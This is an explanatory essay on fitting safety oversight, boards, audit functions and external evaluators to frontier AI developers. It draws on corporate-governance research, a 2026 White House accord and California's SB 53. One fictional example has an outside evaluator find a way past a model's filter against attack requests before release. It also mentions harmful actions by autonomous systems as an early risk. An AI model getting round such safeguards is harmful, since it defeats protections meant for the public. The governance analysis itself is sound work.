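# Fitting safety oversight and board structures to the risks of different frontier AI developers

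## The people and bodies that oversee safety in an AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, place the boundary at general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Overseeing safety means finding out how dangerous a model is, deciding whether to train, use or release it, and checking that the decision-makers follow the rules they have announced. Several bodies share this work. Most are ordinary parts of corporate governance, so company law determines much of what they can do.

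### Boards and their committees

In a typical company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers run the business. Most publicly traded American corporations incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the usual starting point. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board either manages the company itself or directs the people who do. Boards of large companies do the latter. They set strategy, oversee risk and can replace senior executives. The state's own guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, adds that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director with or without a reason, but a company can reserve some seats for a special class of shares, as Anthropic has done for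 its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A board can delegate part of its work to a committee of one or more directors. In Delaware, the bylaws or a board resolution can give a committee all the board's powers over the management of the company, except the power to change the bylaws or to approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Neither exception covers releasing an AI model, so a board could give a committee the final decision on releases.

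A board safety committee is a group of directors whom the board charges with overseeing safety decisions and receiving reports on them; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example. The committee's power depends on the board's resolution. If the resolution gives it authority to decide, it can refuse a release and the managers must comply unless the full board steps in, but if it only advises, the chief executive can go ahead even when it recommends a delay. The Delaware Code describes committees made up of directors only, so a panel of outside scientists or employees is not a board committee in the legal sense, and it can only advise unless a contract, the managers or the company's charter give it more authority.

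Delegation does not usually relieve the board of responsibility. *Supervisory expectations for the management body* (2025), written by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, for the firms it supervises, keeps the board accountable for whatever it delegates to committees. The document does not cover AI developers as such, but the principle is familiar. Delaware law, however, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, committees or carefully chosen experts. A director who approves a release after reading a safety report that looks competent but is mistaken may therefore have breached no legal duty.

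It therefore matters who writes the reports. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives who act on its behalf have most of the information, which economists call a principal-agent problem.

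Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions define this as a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding certificate. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. This requirement creates no duty to the affected people themselves, and an informed and disinterested decision satisfies it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the requirement, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its stockholders on the benefit at least every two years, but outside certification is optional. This legal form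 therefore gives a board more room to put safety ahead of profit, but gives outsiders very little power to make it do so.

### The three lines

The "three lines" model is the standard way to divide responsibilities below the board. It comes from the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, and according to Schuett most listed companies use it. The first line runs the business and its controls. In a frontier developer, this would be the teams that train, secure and ship models. The second line oversees risk by providing expertise and by monitoring and challenging the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the controls and risk management work, and reports to the board.

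The lines describe roles rather than departments, and a safety team at an AI company often fills two of them. Its researchers do first-line work when they build a filter against dangerous requests and second-line work when they judge whether the filter is good enough, so they may be reviewing their own product. The IIA accepts this blending but warns that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, even if they report directly to the board.

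Internal audit gets its independence from a specific set of arrangements. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets the chief audit executive in private without managers present. The auditors have free access to people and data, take no management decisions, and decline to vouch for activities they have recently run themselves. Schuett explains the difference from a risk officer well. The chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running; the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report. (People also use "internal audit" loosely for any check that a company makes on itself. The narrower meaning is the useful one here, since an in-house review that reports to the head of research has none of these protections.)

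### The rules that the bodies apply

Auditors and committees can check a frontier developer's decisions mainly against its safety framework, the company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. According to *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a framework should identify the risks, set thresholds, describe how the company will test for them, list the safeguards required at each threshold, and state who inside the company ensures compliance.

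A capability threshold is a defined level of model ability at which stricter safeguards or reviews become due. One example is the point where a model could give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. Companies use these thresholds as a stand-in for risk, which is much harder to measure. When the Frontier Model Forum wrote its brief, every published framework included a commitment to act if safeguards fell behind capabilities, such as by restricting development or release, but companies can rewrite their own frameworks.

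The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to adopting a framework and notifying the EU's AI Office of it. They also commit to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests along the way at trigger points, which they may define by time, by the computing power used so far or by who has access. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the code also requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. The code does not specify whether this must be an employee or a hired firm.

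### Evaluators and auditors from outside

External evaluators are outside bodies that test a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. External auditors check whether a company's controls work as stated and whether it keeps its commitments. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into a computer network, while an auditor might check whether the company secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the date it claims.

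Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues call any measurement of a model or an organisation "evaluation" and the confirmation of a particular claim "verification". They want a frontier AI audit to include both, with deep and secure access to non-public information, so their auditors would sometimes also test models. The narrower distinction between testing models and auditing companies is still useful because the two services are at very different stages. Developers already commission model tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered how companies govern themselves or whether they comply with their own frameworks.

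### One model from training to release

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, is training a model called Heron. Alder's safety framework includes a cyber threshold. Once a model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software without expert help, Alder must guard the model's weights more tightly and put stronger safeguards in place before releasing it.

The safety team tests Heron at intervals during training, and halfway through, its cyber scores jump. The team can run more tests, report the result to its superiors and recommend a pause, but at Alder the power to order one belongs to the executive in charge of the model. That executive must now decide whether Heron is close enough to the threshold to justify slowing a very expensive training run.

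After training finishes, Alder's engineers start using Heron to write code, months before any customer sees it. A review process that begins with the release decision would miss this stage, but internal auditors can already check who has access to the weights, whether the logs record what Heron does on the company's systems, and whether the safety team ran its tests when it said it did. They find that forty people have access to the weights, though the framework allows only ten, and report this to the managers and the board. The managers are responsible for fixing it, because auditors who ran the access list could not then audit it independently.

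An external evaluator then gets three weeks of access. It confirms that Heron has crossed the cyber threshold and finds a way round the filter that should block requests for attacks. Alder repairs the filter and the evaluator tries again. Brundage and colleagues cite real cases in which government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. They also note how much influence the developer has over the timing, scope and publication of such work. If Alder's contract had allowed only three days, the evaluator might have missed the flaw, and if it had barred the evaluator from publishing, the public might not have learned of it.

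The executive now has to decide whether to release Heron, delay it or offer it to a few trusted customers first. She has the safety team's recommendation and the evaluator's report, and a rival's launch is a week away. The board safety committee is the last body that can change the outcome before Heron's launch. If it has authority over releases, it can overrule her; if it is advisory, it can raise its concerns with the full board, provided the board meets in time. Either way, the committee can act only on the information it receives. A two-page summary from the executive may leave out the forty people and the broken filter, but the committee will know about both if it also receives the evaluator's full report and speaks privately with the chief audit executive.

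The external auditor makes its annual visit to Alder some months later and examines the company's conduct more than Heron itself. It checks whether the stronger safeguards went in before the launch and whether the committee saw the bad result. The auditor cannot undo the release, and neither can Alder if it has published Heron's weights for anyone to download. But the auditor can expose a broken promise and make the next one harder to break. Brundage and colleagues want this check to happen sooner, by adding reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring to the periodic visits.

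### Why these companies are hard to oversee

Every large company has some version of Alder's problems, but they are worse at frontier developers, mainly because of who would be harmed. Corporate governance developed largely to protect shareholders from managers. A cyber-attack or an engineered pathogen would mostly harm people who have no shares, no vote and, as Brundage and colleagues stress, little ability to inspect the systems that put them at risk. Shareholders may even gain from a fast release. The company's own testers also work under pressure to release quickly, and Schuett observes that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who build it.

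Expertise is a second difficulty. A bank's board can hire auditors from a large, long-established profession, but testing a frontier model requires specialists whom Gomez and colleagues describe as scarce, as well as secure access to the developer's infrastructure. The people who understand a model best therefore tend to have a stake in its release, and independent reviewers often lack the access they need to judge it.

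Oversight of most products can focus on the point of sale, but a frontier model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Gomez and colleagues list theft of the model, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by an autonomous system among these early risks.

Different kinds of developer probably need different bodies with different powers, because the same body does different work in different companies. A developer that publishes its weights gets little protection from an audit that starts after release. One that keeps its strongest model for its own staff may never decide whether to release it, so a committee that can only veto releases might never be able to act. A start-up with sixty employees may struggle to find anyone for an internal audit team who did not help build the system being audited.

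## Fitting oversight to each company or holding all to one standard

A sixty-person start-up, a division of a listed conglomerate and a company that publishes its model weights may all train frontier models. One response is tailored oversight, whose structure varies with the developer's risk profile, meaning the features that determine how much harm it could cause and how likely that is. These features are the capabilities of its models, how it releases them and uses them internally, its security, its size and its incentives. The alternative is a common standard, which requires every covered developer to adopt the same oversight structure. Opponents usually call this "one size fits all". The disagreement is much older than AI, and researchers have tested parts of it on thousands of ordinary companies.

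### The idea of fit

The idea behind tailoring oversight to each company is what organisation theorists call contingency theory. Under this theory, no structure is best for every organisation, and performance depends on how well the structure fits circumstances such as the organisation's size, its technology and how fast its market changes.

Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker set out an early version of the theory in *The Management of Innovation* (1961), a study of about twenty Scottish and English firms, many of which were trying to move into electronics. In the firms they called "mechanistic", each person had a fixed task, information went up the hierarchy and instructions came down. In "organic" firms, people redefined their jobs as the work changed and took advice from whoever knew most, regardless of rank. Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable conditions and the organic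 form new technology, and that neither was better in general.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared ten companies in plastics, packaged food and containers for *Organization and Environment* (1967). In plastics, where the science and the market kept changing, the more successful companies let their departments develop very different goals and working habits, and assigned certain people to coordinate them. Container makers faced steadier conditions and could rely on the ordinary hierarchy. A frontier developer looks like an extreme version of the plastics company. Its researchers, security staff and sales staff want different things on different timescales, so it probably needs more deliberate ways of settling their conflicts than a container maker does.

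In *The Contingency Theory of Organizations* (2001), Lex Donaldson described how organisations come to fit their circumstances. When a company grows or changes its technology, its old structure stops suiting it, performance falls, and the managers reorganise. This is a concern if AI companies are expected to tailor their own oversight, because a company with good results can keep an unsuitable structure for years. A developer with weak safety oversight might have excellent results until an accident, which would mostly hurt people outside the company.

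Critics object that fit is hard to measure. We can't test the advice that structure should suit circumstances until someone states which structures suit which circumstances, and by how much. Johannes Pennings tested the theory on retail brokerage offices in 1975 and found that an office's structure strongly affected its performance, but he found much weaker evidence that the match between structure and market mattered.

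A related objection is that people often judge fit after the fact. An observer can call a company's structure a good fit if the company prospers and a bad one if it fails, so no outcome counts against the theory. A developer that does not want an independent safety committee can exploit this vagueness by claiming to be the kind of company that does not need one.

A fair test has to name the circumstance in advance and check whether the effect of the structure changes with it. In its simplest form, the test estimates an equation:

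performance = a + b × structure + c × (structure × circumstance)

Adding one unit of the structure, such as one more outside director, changes performance by b + c × circumstance. Contingency theory is the claim that c is not zero. If c is zero, the same change helps or harms every company equally, so a common standard can ignore their differences without any loss in performance.

### What studies of company boards have found

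Listed companies publish who sits on their boards and how the business performs, so boards are convenient for this test. Most studies measure performance by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A high Q suggests that investors think the managers are using the assets well.

The best-known study, *Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2008), found that complex companies, which need more advice, have larger boards with more outside directors. Across all companies, Q was highest where boards were either very small or very large, because it rose with board size in complex companies and fell with it in simple ones. The study also found some evidence that research-intensive companies have a higher share of insiders on their boards and that their Q rises with that share, presumably because outsiders cannot easily replace what the insiders know. A frontier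 developer is both complex and research-intensive, so the first result suggests a larger board with more outsiders, while the second suggests a higher share of insiders.

The kind of complexity seems to matter as well. Loughran, McDonald and Yang (2025), in *Board Size and Firm Complexity*, counted 53 words associated with complexity, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", in American annual reports from 1995 to 2022, covering more than 75,000 company-years. Companies that used more of these words generally had larger boards, but those with a lot of legal or financial complexity had smaller ones. Q fell when a company with high financial complexity had a large board. Loughran and colleagues suggest that specialised and confidential matters need a small group that watches closely. Safety work at an AI developer is also specialised and confidential, which is a reason to prefer a small committee,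 though only by analogy.

All such comparisons share a weakness because companies choose their boards, and a company's success may influence its choice. In *The Determinants of Board Structure*, Linck, Netter and Yang (2007) explained up to 45 per cent of the variation in board structure and concluded that companies shape their boards according to the benefits and drawbacks of monitoring and advice. The factors that shape a board could also affect performance directly.

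Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided much of this problem by studying a change in the law. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors. Some companies already complied, but others had to add outsiders. They used these forced changes to estimate how outsiders affect performance, and examined whether the effect depended on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the company. They judged this difficulty by how many stock analysts followed the company, how far the analysts' forecasts missed and how much the analysts disagreed.

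These figures come from a 2007 draft of the article, and the published ones may differ somewhat. The sample covered 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005, and 36 per cent of them did not meet the new rule in 2000. Adding outsiders made no clear difference on average, but the average combined two opposite effects. Where information was easy to get, raising the share of outsiders by ten percentage points, which is one more outsider on a board of ten, raised the annual return on assets by 2.9 points and Q by 19 per cent. Where information was hard to get, the same change cut the return on assets by 3.9 points and Q by 31 per cent. This means c in the equation above was clearly negative.

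The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. By the same estimates, one extra outsider raised stock returns by 88 per cent over the period at companies that were easy to understand, which is hard to believe. The method also assumes that failing the new rule affected a company only through its board, but the Act changed accounting and disclosure rules at the same time. Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the dynamics of internal corporate governance*, studied 6,000 companies with a different statistical method, which allows for the effect of past performance on the present board. They found no causal relation between board structure and current performance. The paper's 2007 version had already reported this result for 1991 to 2003.

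Duchin and colleagues' draft also contains a small model that bears on whether companies can be trusted to tailor their own oversight. In the model, D is a company's value when outsiders control the board minus its value when insiders do. D falls as it becomes harder for outsiders to learn about the company. Shareholders want outsiders in control whenever D is above zero, but the chief executive gets a private benefit, B, from a board of colleagues, so he or she accepts outsiders only when D is greater than B.

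If D is 10, 3 and −5 at three imaginary companies and B is 5 at each, shareholders would want outsiders to control the first two boards, but the chief executives would allow it only at the first. An observer would see outsiders in control at the company that is easiest to understand and insiders in control at the other two, and may well conclude that each board fits its company, even though the second company has the wrong board. Self-serving tailoring therefore varies with circumstances in the same direction as honest tailoring, and a regulator cannot tell them apart by checking whether the variation looks sensible. In the actual data, companies that outsiders found hard to understand had about 3 per cent fewer outside directors, so they adjusted their boards only slightly.

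Britain tried an approach between tailoring and a common standard. Under the Combined Code, which applied from the end of 1998 to October 2004, a listed company could follow each provision or explain why it did not. In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005) used the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies to check compliance with eight provisions, such as splitting the jobs of chairman and chief executive and setting up an audit committee of non-executive directors. Average compliance with a provision rose from 77 per cent to 91 per cent over the period.

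The explanations were much less impressive. Companies gave no reason for 17 per cent of departures, although the code required one, and most of the reasons they did give were boilerplate. Reuters, for example, told shareholders in 1999 that it considered a senior independent director "unnecessary at present". GlaxoSmithKline did better by defending its executives' long notice periods as a way to protect its intellectual property, which someone could at least check. Only about two in ten departures came with a reason that specific. Companies also tended to repeat the same poor excuse every year until they complied, which suggests that they were not adjusting their governance to changing circumstances.

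Yet companies that complied with the code or gave specific reasons for departing from it returned about 5 per cent a year more to shareholders than those that gave vague reasons or none. Adjusting for company size and valuation widened the gap to more than 12 per cent, though Arcot and colleagues did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, which may account for some of it. Companies that departed from the code for specific reasons returned about as much as those that complied, so well-argued exceptions seem to have cost investors little. Unexplained departures were often a sign of a badly run company.

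### How much of this carries over to AI developers

All these studies measure benefits to shareholders. An outside director who delays a dangerous release may lower the company's profits and its Q, which these studies would count as a failure. Insiders may raise Q at research-intensive companies partly because they approve projects faster, which is what worries people about frontier AI. A study that covers a few years of share prices would also miss a disaster that happens once in several decades. So we cannot use these studies to determine which board makes a frontier developer safer, and there are far too few frontier developers to run similar studies on them.

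A later British study shows how the shareholder's view could mislead. In *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, Arcot and Bruno (2018) found that companies with a dominant shareholder departed from the code more often but did not perform worse. They attribute this to the large shareholder doing the monitoring that the board would otherwise do. That may well protect other investors, but a dominant shareholder monitors the company to protect an investment and has no particular reason to consider strangers who might be harmed by a cyber-attack. An AI company with a powerful founder therefore cannot use this result to excuse a weak safety committee.

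Two findings should also apply to AI developers because they do not depend on how performance is defined. First, outsiders can supervise only what they can understand with reasonable effort, whether they are looking for wasted money or dangerous capabilities. Second, companies that are allowed to choose their own rules or opt out of a code often do so without giving convincing reasons.

### The case for tailoring

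Cost is the most familiar argument for tailoring oversight. In the blog discussion *All Firms Are Not Alike*, the economist Klein (2006) pointed out that compliance takes a much larger share of revenue at small listed companies than at large ones. He thought this helped explain why large companies often favour uniform rules. An AI start-up that had to copy the audit department and committee structure of a company like Google would spend money and senior staff time that Google would hardly notice. If the rule drove start-ups out, the largest developers would face less competition and the public might be no safer.

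The best reply is that a company's headcount is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Sixty people with enough computing power can train a dangerous model, and a company that can afford a frontier training run can usually afford to have someone check its controls. Cost is a better argument for a cheaper check, such as hiring an outside firm instead of keeping a permanent department, than for no check.

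A better argument for fitting oversight to each company is that few people can test a frontier model, and they cannot serve on every committee and audit team. If the law required several independent AI experts on every board, some companies would fill the seats with distinguished people who could not follow the reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley results suggest that this could do harm as well as waste money, since outsiders who do not understand a company may push it in the wrong direction. One developer might do better with two knowledgeable directors and a strong outside evaluator, and another with a larger committee.

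But a company partly controls how hard it is for outsiders to understand. A developer can help them by giving directors the full test results, letting evaluators use the model before release and allowing auditors to interview staff, or it can make itself very hard to understand. If a rule excused opaque companies from outside oversight because outsiders would be ineffective there, every company that disliked oversight would have a reason to become opaque. When information is hard to get, it is more sensible to require the company to provide it.

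Developers also create different hazards, and tailoring oversight to these seems hardest to avoid. A single review schedule cannot suit both a company that publishes its weights and one that keeps its strongest model for its own staff. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and change its safeguards after launch, so it needs reviewers who keep working then too.

Oversight is hard to tailor because someone has to decide which hazards each developer presents. The developer knows its own models best, but it benefits from a low risk rating. Its hazards may also change with the next model while its committees and contracts stay the same. Tailoring therefore needs an agreed way to measure risk and someone other than the developer to apply it.

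### The case for a common standard

A common standard makes companies comparable. If one developer's auditor tests whether the company followed its own safety framework, and another's tests whether a model can help build a weapon, two clean reports mean different things. Customers, insurers and governments cannot use them to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Arcot and colleagues could count departures from the British code only because every company faced the same provisions.

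A common reporting form makes companies easier to compare, but it can also make them look alike when their practices differ, and people who read the forms may stop asking about those practices. Two developers could each report that an independent committee met four times last year, even if one committee delayed a release by a month and the other only listened to presentations.

The most serious argument for a common standard is that companies left to choose will avoid the oversight they most need. Barzuza (2016), in *Do Heterogeneous Firms Select Their Right “Size” of Corporate Governance Arrangements?*, argues that a company needs strict governance when competition and investors do little to discipline its managers, but that this lack of discipline also lets the managers refuse it. When a company first sells its shares, investors often cannot tell how badly it needs strict governance, so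 they pay an average price for a promise to adopt it. The companies that would benefit most therefore gain too little from making that promise.

Barzuza reviewed dozens of studies and found little evidence that companies choose the governance that suits them. Companies that the law forced to add independent directors benefited more than those that added them by choice. Managers fought shareholders' proposals for reform harder at companies with weak governance. Some evidence did suggest sensible tailoring. Small companies, which face higher relative costs, adopted fewer constraints, and companies with unusually poor results were more likely to accept reforms. Barzuza doubts that the companies with poor results were those that most needed reform, since a bad year may be temporary. In the Sarbanes-Oxley results, however, compulsion helped where outsiders could easily learn about the company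 and hurt where they could not.

Supporters of a common standard also fear that developers will compete by weakening their oversight. If one developer can skip a month of outside testing, it may launch a month earlier, and its rivals will feel pressure to do the same. Companies can already shop for lenient rules in ordinary corporate law. Nevada imposes looser duties on directors than Delaware does, and Barzuza reports, from separate work with David Smith, that companies incorporated in Nevada have to correct their published accounts exceptionally often. That comparison doesn't show whether Nevada's law makes companies careless or attracts careless ones, but either explanation would weaken the case for letting companies choose their own rules.

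A common standard does not end the race by itself. If companies negotiate the standard among themselves, they may settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. If a government sets it and gets it wrong, every developer will have the same blind spot. Tailoring oversight to each company at least produces some variety, so one company's method may catch a problem that another's would miss. I would not put too much weight on this, because variety helps only if developers share what they find, and a race gives them reasons not to.

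### A minimum floor

The usual compromise is to set a small set of common requirements for all covered developers and allow tailoring beyond them. Barzuza similarly advises policymakers to consider how far mandatory law could apply selectively to companies with different needs. The main difficulty is deciding which requirements belong in the common set.

Arcot and colleagues offer a practical test of when flexibility is worth keeping. For each provision of the British code, they divided the number of specific explanations for non-compliance by the number of cases with no explanation. A high ratio meant that companies often had real reasons to depart from the provision, while a low ratio meant that they mostly used the flexibility to avoid it. Flexibility was least useful for the rules that at least a third of directors be non-executive, that most of those be independent, and that the pay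 committee consist only of independent directors. More than 95 per cent of companies already met the first two by 2004, so making them compulsory would have affected few companies. Flexibility was more useful for the rule on a senior independent director, where companies gave varied and believable reasons for not complying.

The same question applies to AI developers, although nobody has collected the answers. It is hard to think of a good reason for a frontier developer to let only the people who built a safeguard check it, or to keep a bad test result from its directors. Independent checking and directors' access to results therefore seem to belong in the floor. There are plenty of good reasons for not employing a full audit department, or for holding the main review before internal use at one company and before the release of the weights at another, so those choices belong above the floor.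 Legal thresholds could determine which developers the floor covers.

Above the minimum standard, a developer could still have to explain its choices, but an explanation is useful only if someone reads it and can act on it. The British code left that job to shareholders, who mostly didn't do it. Morrison, a supermarket chain, failed to comply with six of the eight provisions for years, and shareholders apparently did not complain while the company prospered. They pushed for change after Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, in 2004 and issued a series of profit warnings. Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005. An AI developer's explanations would need a reader who cares about harm to the public and acts before something goes wrong.

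A minimum standard might also lead developers to do only what it requires. The British companies that gave up their exceptions went straight to formal compliance. The standard could instead be so vague that every company already meets it.

### The White House accord

The largest American attempt at common oversight so far is the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The text, which the Tribune quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits covering its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as the company intends). Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported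 by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed on 3 December | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models in training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What makes the controls "robust" |
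| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | The team's size, budget and place in the company |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, what to test and what to publish |
| Independent board committee | To have directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | How the committee works and what it does about a serious finding |

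If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, its own minimum standards won't be due for another month, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against. The board committee should review compliance by the end of that same month, probably before the auditor has finished anything substantial. The commitment about the committee is also the weakest, since the companies promised only to aim for it.

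All six signatories made the same four promises, though they have little in common beyond their work on AI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, while Google belongs to a listed group with many other businesses. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips. Meta and Nvidia have published the weights of some of their models, whereas Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps the weights private. Elon Musk signed for xAI, and CNA lists SpaceX, another of his companies, in xAI's place at the December meeting.

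The promises are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review explains that it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and gives no agency the job of checking compliance. It also does not define an independent auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The internal team resembles internal audit, but the quoted text does not require it to be independent of the managers whose controls it checks.

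Defenders see this looseness as a strength. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised the accord for letting companies adapt as their models change and choose auditors without a government licensing scheme. It also argued that public promises could have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, might act against a company that broke them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments "a significant positive step" in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but he had signed the accord himself, so his praise is not strong evidence. The National Law Review argued more cautiously that requiring effective controls and independent tests could stay useful longer than a rule about exactly how to build a model.

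The enforcement argument works only for promises specific enough that a breach would be obvious. A company that had hired no auditor by the deadline would clearly have broken its promise. But a company with poor controls could go on calling them robust, and the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would settle the matter. It also criticizes the accord for placing no obligations on new developers that have not signed, and for giving smaller companies no say in standards that may one day bind them. If the six largest signatories write those standards to suit their own departments and budgets, Klein's suspicion about large companies and uniform rules will look well founded. The Cato Institute also worries that the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short.

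The accord has a precedent in the voluntary commitments on testing, security and information-sharing that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 from a group of companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to the commitments, and only some said explicitly that they would (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop also cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which had found progress on adversarial testing and cybersecurity but more work to do on public reports of what the systems could do and on ways for outsiders to report problems. The companies had apparently moved faster on internal work than on opening themselves to scrutiny.

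That pattern makes the gaps in the accord more worrying. The accord fixes which bodies every developer should have, which is already a real common standard for six such different companies. It leaves open how independent those bodies are, what they may see and what happens after they find a problem, and the companies have the least excuse for differing on these points. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time. The National Law Review suggests that regulators could then set minimum standards for auditors' independence, testing, reporting, confidentiality and fixing problems, while developers and evaluators worked out most of the technical detail. An open-weight developer and a company that keeps its models on its own servers could meet those standards with quite different tests, but neither could choose an auditor with a stake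 in the outcome or keep a bad result from its board.

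## Measuring a developer's risk and grading duties by it

Fitting oversight to a developer, beyond any minimum that applies to all developers, starts with measuring that developer's risk. The risk profile has six main parts, which call for different oversight bodies.

### The parts of a risk profile

Capability tests are the most direct measure of risk. Evaluators give a model tasks such as finding a flaw in well-defended software, then compare its results with the developer's capability threshold. A high score proves that the model can do the task, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators had too little time or wrote poor prompts. Evaluators should therefore report how long they had, which tools the model could use and whether its safeguards were on. External evaluators are best placed to run these tests. If a model crosses a threshold, the board safety committee should be told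 immediately, because someone with authority has to decide whether to continue.

Forecasts of capability are useful too, because they give the board time to hire an evaluator before it needs one. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has each signatory estimate when it will next have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates.

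Outsiders have a harder time seeing how a company uses its models internally. The useful measures are how many employees and automated agents can run an unreleased model, what they let it change (a document, or the company's own code), how long it works without a person checking, and how many weeks pass before anyone outside the company tests it. Internal auditors can verify most of these from access lists and logs. The board committee should have to approve wide internal use as well as releases.

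Anyone can observe whether a developer publishes its models' weights. If it does, oversight has to happen before publication, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and people who have them can train the safeguards away. External evaluators should therefore try to strip the safeguards from an open model before they test it, and the committee should see the result before the developer publishes the weights.

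The number of users determines how far an ordinary fault would spread. A developer can count accounts, business customers and requests, but for open weights it has only download figures, which leave out copies that people pass on. User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of the worst misuse, because one user may be enough to release a pathogen. A large user base mainly adds to the work of the risk officers who watch for abuse and respond to incidents.

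Security affects the value of every other precaution, since a company can't control who uses a model after someone steals it. Good measures of security are how many people can copy the weights, whether any of them could do so alone, and how long the company takes to notice a staged break-in. Internal auditors can check the access lists throughout the year, and an external auditor can arrange the break-in without warning the security team.

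Commercial pressure is the hardest part to measure because no company records it directly. Indirect signs include how many months of cash the company has left and how much of its executives' pay depends on a launch. A better sign is how often managers cut a test short or overruled the safety team when a rival was about to launch, because this shows how they acted under pressure. Directors who depend on the same investors and executives may feel the pressure too, so the level of pressure should mainly affect who appoints the board and whether a board committee can refuse a release.

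Combining the six parts into one score can mislead. Suppose an assessor rates each part from 1 to 5 and averages the ratings. A company whose model could help someone build a weapon would score 1.7 if it had the lowest rating on everything else, while a company with a harmless model would score 4.3 if it had the highest, although it is hard to see how the second company could cause a catastrophe. It makes more sense to start with capability, because the other parts matter much less without a dangerous model, and then use the rest of the profile to choose the oversight bodies.

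### How current laws sort developers

Legislators have used much cruder measures. California came first with SB 53, which was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts companies by training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue includes that of companies under common control, so a sixty-person laboratory inside a conglomerate can count as large.

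Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, intended uses and similar facts. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They may not punish safety staff who report such a danger.

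Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things, their capability thresholds, their use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the risks of internal use and the "internal governance practices" that put it into effect. They must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

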